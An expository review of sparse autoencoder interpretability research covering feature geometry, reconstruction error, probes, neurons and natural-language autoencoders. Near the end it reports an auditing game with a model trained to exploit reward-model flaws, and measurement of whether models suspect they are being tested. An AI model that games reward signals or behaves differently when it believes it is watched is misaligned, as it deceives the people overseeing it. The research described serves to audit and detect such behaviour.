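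The two accounts differ most clearly on the unstable features. The theory requires any 2K atoms to be linearly independent, which rules out three atoms in the same plane if K is at least 2. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data with 20 features in one plane, and those were the features that different autoencoders did not recover consistently. If parts of a language model's activation space are like this, the theory fails there, though it may still hold for the rest.

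Researchers could test the two accounts by collecting the unmatched features from many small autoencoders and looking for them in a much larger autoencoder trained on the same language model. If those features are rare atoms that each run happened to pick up or miss, the larger autoencoder should contain most of them. If they are arbitrary ways of dividing a shared region, the larger autoencoder should divide that region differently again.

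Researchers could also repeat the first-letter experiment with larger dictionaries and several limits on the number of active features. Absorption in Gemma 2 2B increased between dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. According to the atomic theory, absorption should eventually decline, and the "starts with S" feature should fire on "short" again. A meta-SAE would provide a further check. If large dictionaries consist of atoms, their decoder directions should become harder to build from a small set of parts. The median cosine between the directions of two-letter prefix features did fall from 0.144 at 32,768 features to 0.008 at 131,072, but that was in an embedding model.

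## Concepts that do not fit one feature, and what the reconstruction leaves out

Sparse autoencoders describe every activation as a sum of separate features, and the theory of atomic features assumes that activations really have this structure. But a concept could occupy a shape, such as a circle, instead of a single direction, and concepts could combine in ways other than addition.

### Days of the week in a circle

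Some of the first evidence that large language models arrange related concepts in shapes came from sparse autoencoders. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the features of a dictionary by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, then rebuilt activations using one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, one group produced seven clusters, one for each day of the week, lying in a circle in calendar order. Other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

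A set of points in two dimensions may be two one-dimensional features, as latitude and longitude are if they vary independently. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. Irreducibility is a matter of degree in real data, so they scored 1,000 groups of features on it. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret, and they don't know whether such shapes are rare or the method misses them.

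Sparsity explains why an autoencoder uses many features for one circle, such as the circle that represents the days of the week. Four features pointing up, down, left and right could reconstruct any point on it, but most points would need two of them at once. With seven features, one for each day, only one has to be active at a time. "Wednesday" is an accurate label for one of these features, but the fact that Thursday comes next appears only in the angles between the decoder directions, so inspecting one feature at a time doesn't reveal it.

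To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They moved the activation at the day's token to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of that activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 small also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

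Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a different mechanism in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. To work out which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from this question into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. These neurons also use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12 or 7. The circle of months only becomes detectable at the position where the model answers in layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum.

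The two results are compatible, because changing which month the model reads will change its answer whatever method it then uses to calculate. The circle is therefore good evidence about how the model stores a month, but not about how it does arithmetic with one.

The space between the points on the circle may also represent nothing. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" before a day moves Mistral's activation slightly towards the previous day, as though the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that clock times shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large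 push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle. They acknowledge that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to appear as separate states, so colours or temperatures may be represented differently. A dictionary with one feature per weekday would lose the order of the days but no meaningful values between them.

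### A curve covered by ten features

A quantity with many possible values is harder to divide into features. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model must track the number of characters since the last line break, although it receives tokens rather than characters. The researchers computed the model's average activation for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a curve that twists through six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted the count with an explained variance of 0.985, so a researcher who used only the probe might have concluded that the count lies along a single direction.

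Ten features cover the curve. They come from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can work across several layers. One fires when the count is between about 35 and 55, another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them. A reconstruction from these ten features alone follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. The division isn't arbitrary, since Gurnee and colleagues found the same features in dictionaries of different sizes, though some split according to line width.

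The model uses the curve to decide when to break a line. Removing the six dimensions made its predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break, and substituting the average activation for a different count changed whether it broke the line. To detect the end of a line, attention rotates the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line width. The match is strongest when the count is a certain distance short of the limit. The ten features are accurate, but describing this single operation with features requires many connections between individual count features and width features. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complication a "complexity tax".

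An autoencoder could also represent a shape with a small, fixed group of features that are all active at every point and vary only in strength. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested this on artificial data containing known shapes. The autoencoders came closest to this kind of representation with about four features active at a time. With more active features, many redundant ones fired at each point, and each became less specific. On language models, some features covered short stretches of a shape and others covered much more.

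Bhalla and colleagues argue that shapes explain several known problems with sparse autoencoders, including unpredictable steering and the disagreement between training runs, which Gerasimov and colleagues had reproduced with artificial features in a plane. In steering, adding the "Thursday" direction to an activation for Monday produces the sum of the two, which is usually off the circle. To reach Thursday, the researcher also has to remove "Monday". Shapes are a plausible explanation for both problems, but nobody has measured how much of the instability or failed steering they cause.

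### What each encoder can separate

Whether a concept gets its own feature also depends on the type of autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type builds in an assumption about how concepts are arranged and is suited to finding concepts arranged that way. The argument starts from the region of activation space where a feature fires.

A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a concept can have its own feature only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. Suppose a model represents mild emphasis as strength 1 along some direction and shouting as strength 3. A feature with a threshold of 2 detects shouting, but no threshold detects mild emphasis alone, because any threshold low enough to include 1 also includes 3. The character-count features avoid this problem only because the counts lie along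 a curve that bends, which lets a flat boundary separate the counts from 35 to 55 from the rest. This would be impossible if the counts lay on a straight line.

TopK keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, so the region where a feature fires depends on the other features' activations and can have a more complicated boundary. This helps with concepts that point in different directions, but not with mild emphasis and shouting, which differ only in strength. The fixed number suits a model whose concepts all have the same number of dimensions, but not one in which some are single directions and others are circles. ReLU and JumpReLU can vary the number of active features.

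To test the argument, Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an autoencoder that allows for both complications, and it found concepts that the standard types had missed. A dictionary with no feature for loudness is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent loudness. Finding a feature in both a TopK and a JumpReLU dictionary is also a stricter test than finding it in two TopK runs, because the two runs share the same assumptions.

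### Yellow shovels

An activation may not be the sum of its concepts, even if researchers can read off each concept with a projection. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives the example of a model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space, with dimensions for attributes such as size and furriness. One projection detects "elephant" and another reads off size. But the elephant direction is already a combination of attributes, so adding the animal and its attributes together would count the same content twice. Sparsity would lead an autoencoder to learn features for the animals instead of the attributes, even if the model's later layers also use the attributes.

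Adding an adjective to a noun should be an easier case. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so its activation should keep the features of "shovel" and gain some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 sequences that each start with a noun and add up to five compatible adjectives, such as ones for colour, size or condition. They put each phrase into a sentence beginning "This is a" and recorded which features were active on the noun itself:

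lost share = (features active on the plain noun but not on the described noun) / (features active on the plain noun)

Across eight language models, adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off between 20 and 60% of the noun's features. The share rose as more adjectives were added, though the first usually had the largest effect. In deeper layers, a single adjective switched off about half of the noun's features. Autoencoders did much better on artificial activations made by adding known directions, where sufficiently wide dictionaries kept most of the features of both parts.

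Some of the loss is unavoidable in a TopK autoencoder, which limits how many features can be active at once. At that limit, every feature that "yellow" adds must displace another. The number displaced this way can't exceed the number added, so with a limit of 32, four new features would displace 12.5% of the old ones. The autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models have no fixed limit and still lost features at similar rates.

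Bolik and colleagues also considered interference, since the "yellow" directions could disturb the readings of "shovel" features. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) point out in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that overlapping features interact only when they fire together, and that the overlap can strengthen the total as well as weaken it. Adding random decoder directions to the noun's activation did cause large losses, but in Gemma these were concentrated in the early and middle layers, while the real losses grew with depth. Absorption seems not to be the main cause either, because Matryoshka autoencoders, which are meant to reduce it, showed the same pattern. However, differences between models weaken this comparison, since all the Matryoshka autoencoders were for Gemma and the other types were for other models.

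The share of features lost may also overstate the change. It counts every feature equally, so losing a barely active one matters as much as losing the main "shovel" feature. It also includes features that should switch off, such as one that detects a noun directly after "a". That feature should stop firing once an adjective comes between them, which would help explain why the first adjective has the largest effect. Bolik and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, which would show how much the set of active features changes when the meaning stays the same. Their result is a good reason not to read that set as a list of an object's properties, but it doesn't show that any particular feature is meaningless.

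Bolik and colleagues also compared the sets with human categories, using psychologists' data on which items people place in categories such as "bird" and how typical they find each one. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of active features the words shared, divided by the number active on either word. For raw activations, they used cosine similarity. They then grouped the words by similarity and scored how well the groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The table gives each method's score in its best layer, using the best of up to six autoencoders for each model.

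| Language model | Raw activations | SAE feature sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.463 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.444 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.304 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

Overall, the feature sets did no better than the raw activations. They were slightly ahead in the three largest Gemma models, but their results came from the best of six autoencoders, which gives them an advantage. They also have a disadvantage, because counting shared features ignores how strongly each feature is active, while cosine similarity takes strength into account. Neither method reproduced people's judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and in most categories the correlation was close to zero. An autoencoder trained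 to copy activations is unlikely to add a human ranking that the activations don't show.

### Features as products of fillers and roles

"The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same concepts, so a plain list of concepts can't tell them apart. An autoencoder can get around this with separate features for "actor as subject" and "actor as object". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that such features are products of two simpler things, a filler (the content, such as "actor") and a role (its position, such as "subject"). An activation is then approximately

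h ≈ W(f_actor ⊗ r_subject + f_see ⊗ r_verb + f_chef ⊗ r_object) + b

where each f is a filler's vector and each r is a role's. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table, and W and b convert the sum of the tables into an activation.

For example, let "actor" be (1, 2) and "chef" be (3, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). If we ignore the verb, a sentence with the actor as subject and the chef as object gives a table whose first column is (1, 2) and whose second is (3, 1). Swapping the actor and the chef swaps the columns, so the two sentences have different representations even though they have the same parts. Real role vectors won't be this simple, but if they are linearly independent, a projection can still recover the filler in each role.

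Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on sentences of this one form, using 77 occupations and five verbs, in three language models and three embedding models. They fitted the filler and role vectors to the activations, then calculated an autoencoder's weights directly from those vectors, with one feature for each pair. These calculated autoencoders explained 92 to 99% of the variance, compared with 97 to 99% for TopK autoencoders trained in the usual way. In all six models, the calculated features matched the intended pairs better than the TopK features did.

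On this account, a feature can be meaningful without being basic. "Actor as subject" fires on the right sentences and has an accurate label, but it shares a filler with "actor as object" and a role with "chef as subject". The dictionary lists all three as separate units. It would need 159 features to cover these sentences, while the account builds the same features from 82 fillers and three roles. The best evidence that the parts are real is that vectors fitted to some filler-role pairs also worked for pairs that Zhang and McCoy held out. The parts also predict behaviour. When the model had to name the subject, adding a calculated difference between fillers to the activation affected the answers almost exactly as copying in a real activation did.

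However, the researchers chose the roles in advance, and every sentence had the same structure. The fit was also looser for the language models, capturing somewhat over 60% of the variance in at least one case. Researchers don't yet know which roles, if any, a model uses for ordinary text. Letter case would be simple to test. A dictionary might have accurate features for "STOP" and "HELP" even if the model represents each by combining a word with a letter case. To check, researchers could fit vectors for words and for letter cases, then test them on capitalised words left out of the fitting.

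### The part that no feature explains

The features in a dictionary never account for the whole activation. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The tests on artificial data showed that explained variance can be high even when the directions are wrong. It also treats all errors of the same size as equally important. A more direct test replaces the real activation with the reconstruction and measures how much worse the language model predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this with their dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, the model predicted about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

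Researchers often express this cost as the share of the loss that the reconstruction recovers, compared with replacing the activation with zeros:

recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

This measure can make a substantial drop in performance look small, because setting a whole layer's activations to zero ruins the model's predictions. If the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.1 and the loss with zeros is 10, the reconstruction recovers 98.6% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing. But the model typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability than it did with its original activations.

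Some of the error comes from features that a larger dictionary would include. Joshua Engels and colleagues examined the rest in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using autoencoders for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They split the error into a linear part, which a linear function of the activation can predict, and a nonlinear part, which it can't. The nonlinear part worsens the model's predictions in proportion to its size. It was also harder to break down with another autoencoder, which suggests that it contains fewer undiscovered features of the usual kind and so won't disappear with larger dictionaries.

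Representing a continuous shape with separate features could produce some of this nonlinear error. If seven evenly spaced features cover a continuous circle and only one is active at a time, the reconstruction is perfect at each feature's own direction but misses 19% of the squared length halfway between two neighboring features. It is unknown whether this accounts for much of the error in language models.

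Ablating features leaves the reconstruction error in place, which affects what researchers can conclude from the result. If a model keeps writing in capitals after researchers remove every capital-letter feature in a layer, the information may have survived in the part of the activation that the dictionary did not capture. They could check by training a probe to detect capitals from the error alone.

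## How SAE features compare with probes, neurons and verbal descriptions

If SAE features are the concepts a language model uses, they should be useful for tasks that involve those concepts. In 2025, several teams compared them with probes and other simple methods on such tasks, and the simple methods usually did better. By late 2026, some researchers were also arguing that neurons, which most of the field had given up on, are interpretable. By then, Anthropic had also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

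### Probes on 113 tasks

A probe learns from labelled examples and can use whichever direction separates them best, while an autoencoder's directions are fixed before anyone chooses a task. A probe is therefore likely to do better when it has plenty of examples and the new texts resemble them. Features might do better when examples are scarce. If the autoencoder already has a feature for the concept, a researcher with ten examples only has to find it, whereas a probe has to learn a direction with thousands of entries from the same ten.

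In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE features with classifiers trained on raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a place is in Manhattan, and recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. For the SAE method, they trained a simple classifier on only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The competing methods, which ranged from logistic regression to a small neural network, used the raw activation. The researchers scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

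Trying many autoencoders and reporting only the best test score makes the method look better than it is. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues selected a method for each task as a practitioner would, using held-out training data, and then tested it on new texts. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE classifiers added. With plenty of training data, an SAE classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average score on new texts was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone.

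The researchers also cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5%. Under these conditions, SAE classifiers were selected on up to 40 tasks, but including them as an option didn't improve average performance. When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, an SAE classifier had no meaningful advantage over logistic regression.

On eight tasks, the new texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language, and the SAE classifiers often did worse. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The eight features that best separated the training examples included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their labels were, and keeping only the top one raised the AUC on the new texts by 0.024. The same procedure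 raised it by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment. The dictionary therefore contained a good feature for living rooms, and part of the problem was that the automatic selection had added irrelevant ones. Someone can notice this by reading the features' labels, whereas an ordinary probe has no labelled parts to inspect.

AxBench, the benchmark that Arad and colleagues used for steering, also tests detection. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025, found that difference vectors were among the best methods for recognising text about a given concept. A written instruction was the best way to make the model bring the concept into its replies, and fine-tuning came second. SAE features weren't competitive on either test. However, the concepts in AxBench came from the automated labels of SAE features, so a mislabelled feature would fail even if it behaved consistently. Arad and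 colleagues later got much better steering grades from the same kind of feature by choosing features by their effect on the model's output, so poor selection explains some of the steering result.

### Detecting harmful intent

In a 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described testing how well classifiers could detect whether a user wants help with something harmful, a task that matters for safety. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, taking the harmful requests from one public collection and the harmless ones from another. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 deliberately harder prompts from other collections. Some of the harmful requests included new kinds of jailbreak (wording meant to get a model to comply). Other prompts looked harmful but weren't, because they only asked the model to transform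 harmful text, for instance by finding synonyms.

A linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on these new prompts, so the activations clearly contain the information. The best single SAE feature scored lower, though it came close in some cases after the team trained the autoencoders further on chat conversations. Classifiers that used five or more features were almost perfect on prompts like the training ones but did worse than the linear probe on the new ones. The team had expected these classifiers to beat the probe on new prompts, because it thought that harmful intent would consist of a few simpler concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a classifier limited to a few features would have less room to pick up accidental patterns.

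Reconstruction error explains part of the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the raw activation, but only about 0.002 lower on held-out prompts from the original collections. The information lost in reconstruction therefore mattered mainly for the new prompts.

The rest of the gap is harder to interpret. The model may have no single variable for harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder should not have a feature for it, though a probe can still combine many concepts into a useful direction. Or the model may have such a variable and the autoencoder failed to learn it. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was correct, but for practical purposes they counted the result against SAEs either way.

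The team then gave SAE research a lower priority and turned to other subjects, including models trained to deceive. They wrote that this test alone wouldn't have been enough to change their priorities. They were also influenced by the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, by AxBench, and by a study in which SAE features did worse than simpler methods at making a model forget dangerous biology. They argued that if SAEs were a large advance, it should not be so hard to find convincing tasks where SAEs outperform other methods. They didn't drop SAEs entirely, and *Gemma Scope 2* came out later that year.

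### Whether these were the right tasks

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that experiments of this kind test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs represent concepts cleanly or completely. In his view, even if an autoencoder split every activation perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He was also disappointed by the choice of task, since he saw little reason to expect interpretability to help with it.

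A member of the DeepMind team replied that they would have been happy with a result slightly below the probe's, but that a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. In their post, though, the team partly concedes Marks's point, saying that after seeing the results they were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. I think the objection is right about what the experiments can show. They are strong evidence against using SAE features as classifiers, but only weak evidence against the claim that the features are the variables the model itself computes with.

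Marks proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the labels and decides which features a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had tried this on a classifier that predicted professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed the features that seemed to concern gender, and did not need examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession, which an ordinary probe for gender would have required. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than it had looked. Marks still thinks the approach could matter where the right examples are hard to collect. For example, a model that tells people what it believes and one that tells them what they want to hear may give the same answers on all the available data. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common, because a team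 willing to put so much work into interpretability could usually create the missing data.

### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

All these comparisons start with a concept that someone has already chosen. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued against this use of SAEs in their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Searching an SAE's dictionary for features that differ between two sets of texts can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label, which a probe can't do.

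The DeepMind team found an example of this in its own experiment. At first, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation, and the team doubted it would have noticed this without the feature. It removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, so the probe that beat the SAE features was trained on data that SAE features had helped to clean.

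Simple methods can compete with SAEs here too. Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns of the same kind by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of web text and reading the passages that it scored highest. Marks mentions that plain semantic search through the training data also did well on an auditing task that had seemed to show the value of SAEs.

Success at discovery is also weaker evidence that features are the model's concepts. The question-mark feature was useful because it pointed to a difference between two collections of prompts, which the team could confirm by reading the prompts. It would have been just as useful if Gemma never used it. One commenter on the DeepMind post compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can group data usefully even if the groups aren't the true ones. Marks agreed and added that he had never needed SAEs to be more than that.

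### Single neurons in newer models

Researchers adopted SAEs largely because neurons seemed unreadable. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence, including some he had helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread across several unrelated dog neurons, which they took as a sign of superposition. He now says no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

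The neurons in most current language models are more complicated than the ReLU neurons in early studies. Each one multiplies two projections of its input and adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream in proportion to the result:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

contribution to the stream = activation × w

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, and g and u are learned directions. Because u · x can have either sign, a neuron can add w on some texts and subtract it on others. Cammarata calls these two cases poles and treats them as separate units.

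Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2 to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 scored 0 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these triggers were unrelated. Other apparent side jobs come from tools that use only the preceding text. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have side jobs, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear.

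Cammarata himself says that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. His threshold is generous if "one main job, with offshoots" includes both "iy" and "do it yourself". But many descriptions of SAE features also become less accurate at low activation strengths, so holding only neurons to the stricter standard would be unfair. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models are easy to understand.

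Cammarata and four Goodfire colleagues followed the essay with a technical paper in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. They set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those MLPs to zero on every token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small share of strong activations. They then traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output, and grouped these roles into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

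AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in several ways. A language model given only the description could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy for the reason Zhang and Wang gave about SAE labels. For example, one neuron responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes, and the label "Colorado" would do well against random text even though it misses the tornadoes. A second test is harder to pass with an incomplete label. The researchers removed a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

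Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated things, because a neuron can have the same effect on the output in unrelated texts. For example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by the texts that activate it, and the automated description of those texts doesn't mention "John" at all. The 1% figure suggests that this kind of polysemanticity matters less than researchers had assumed, because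 the rest of the context usually determines which meaning applies.

Neurons seem to do about as well as SAE features when compared with methods that use labelled data. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that neurons were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, without requiring a trained dictionary.

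### How many neurons a model needs

Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

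That is about 4,600 neurons per layer across the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. An SAE typically describes one layer's activation with about a hundred features, though it leaves out part of the activation. Explaining a whole prediction with neurons would mean interpreting a great many of them, even if each one were easy to understand.

The group also questions how far results from mixture-of-experts models apply elsewhere. A neuron in one expert receives only the tokens routed to that expert, so it can look selective because the tokens have already been sorted. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The group had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

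Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both sides could be partly right. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. The stream needs compression far more because it carries the output of many layers in a limited number of dimensions. Superposition in both places would also produce too much interference, and she doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. In addition, a method that splits a model's weights into separate components found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas superposition should produce more.

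If Linsefors is right, an SAE trained on MLP neurons, like the one Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, may be solving a problem that doesn't exist. This objection doesn't apply to an SAE trained on the residual stream, which has no ready-made units to read instead. The outputs of earlier neurons don't fully describe the stream, because attention also adds to it. Whether Linsefors is right is far from settled among specialists. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site, still treats neurons as polysemantic because each one contributes to several features depending on the context.

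### Turning an activation into text and back

Probes, neurons and SAE features all give a number for each unit, and a person or a language model then has to work out what the unit means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method, developed at Anthropic, that removes this step. The method is still an autoencoder, but it has a few paragraphs of English in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths.

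It uses two further copies of the language model. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt with a placeholder in it. The researchers replace the placeholder's vector with the activation they want to explain, and the verbalizer writes a description. The second copy, the reconstructor, stops at the layer from which the activation came. It reads the description and produces a vector, and training reduces the distance between this vector and the original activation:

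loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a more accurate reconstruction.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Untrained copies produced nonsense because a model has never received an activation from its middle layers in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many passages and write what a model must be "thinking about" at the end of each, and trained both copies on these summaries first. This gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. Templeton and colleagues reported at least 0.65 for their SAEs, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers who trained the copies scaled every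 activation to the same length.

To test whether the two copies had developed a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What the descriptions revealed

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. Verbal descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model represented the user as probably not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found some.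 An SAE might well have had a feature for Russian that fired in the same places, but it would have been harder to infer from that feature that the model was representing the user's likely first language.

The method also did better than SAEs in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's replies during training. It had learned about the flaws from invented documents and behaved oddly as a result, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind this behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could read the method's descriptions succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data, and agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the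 idea of reward-model bias that connected the behaviours.

A third use was to check whether a model suspects that it is being tested. The descriptions indicated this suspicion on 26% of a standard set of programming problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked that the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. These checks support comparisons between settings, but they don't show that 26% is the true rate.

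### Whether fluent text is better evidence

A description can express things that a list of features can't, such as the difference between Chalmers's "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". But many of the claims in these descriptions are false. On a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the passage never mentions. It was more reliable about themes than about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. False claims did not become rarer during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

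Errors in a verbal description are easy to catch when they concern the passage, which anyone can read, but hard to catch when they concern what the model is thinking. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it can add plausible details that aren't in the activation. The first stage of its training may encourage this, because it learned from summaries containing Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking. An SAE feature's label may also be wrong, but its value is computed from the activation by a single projection followed by a threshold, which leaves much less room for invented detail.

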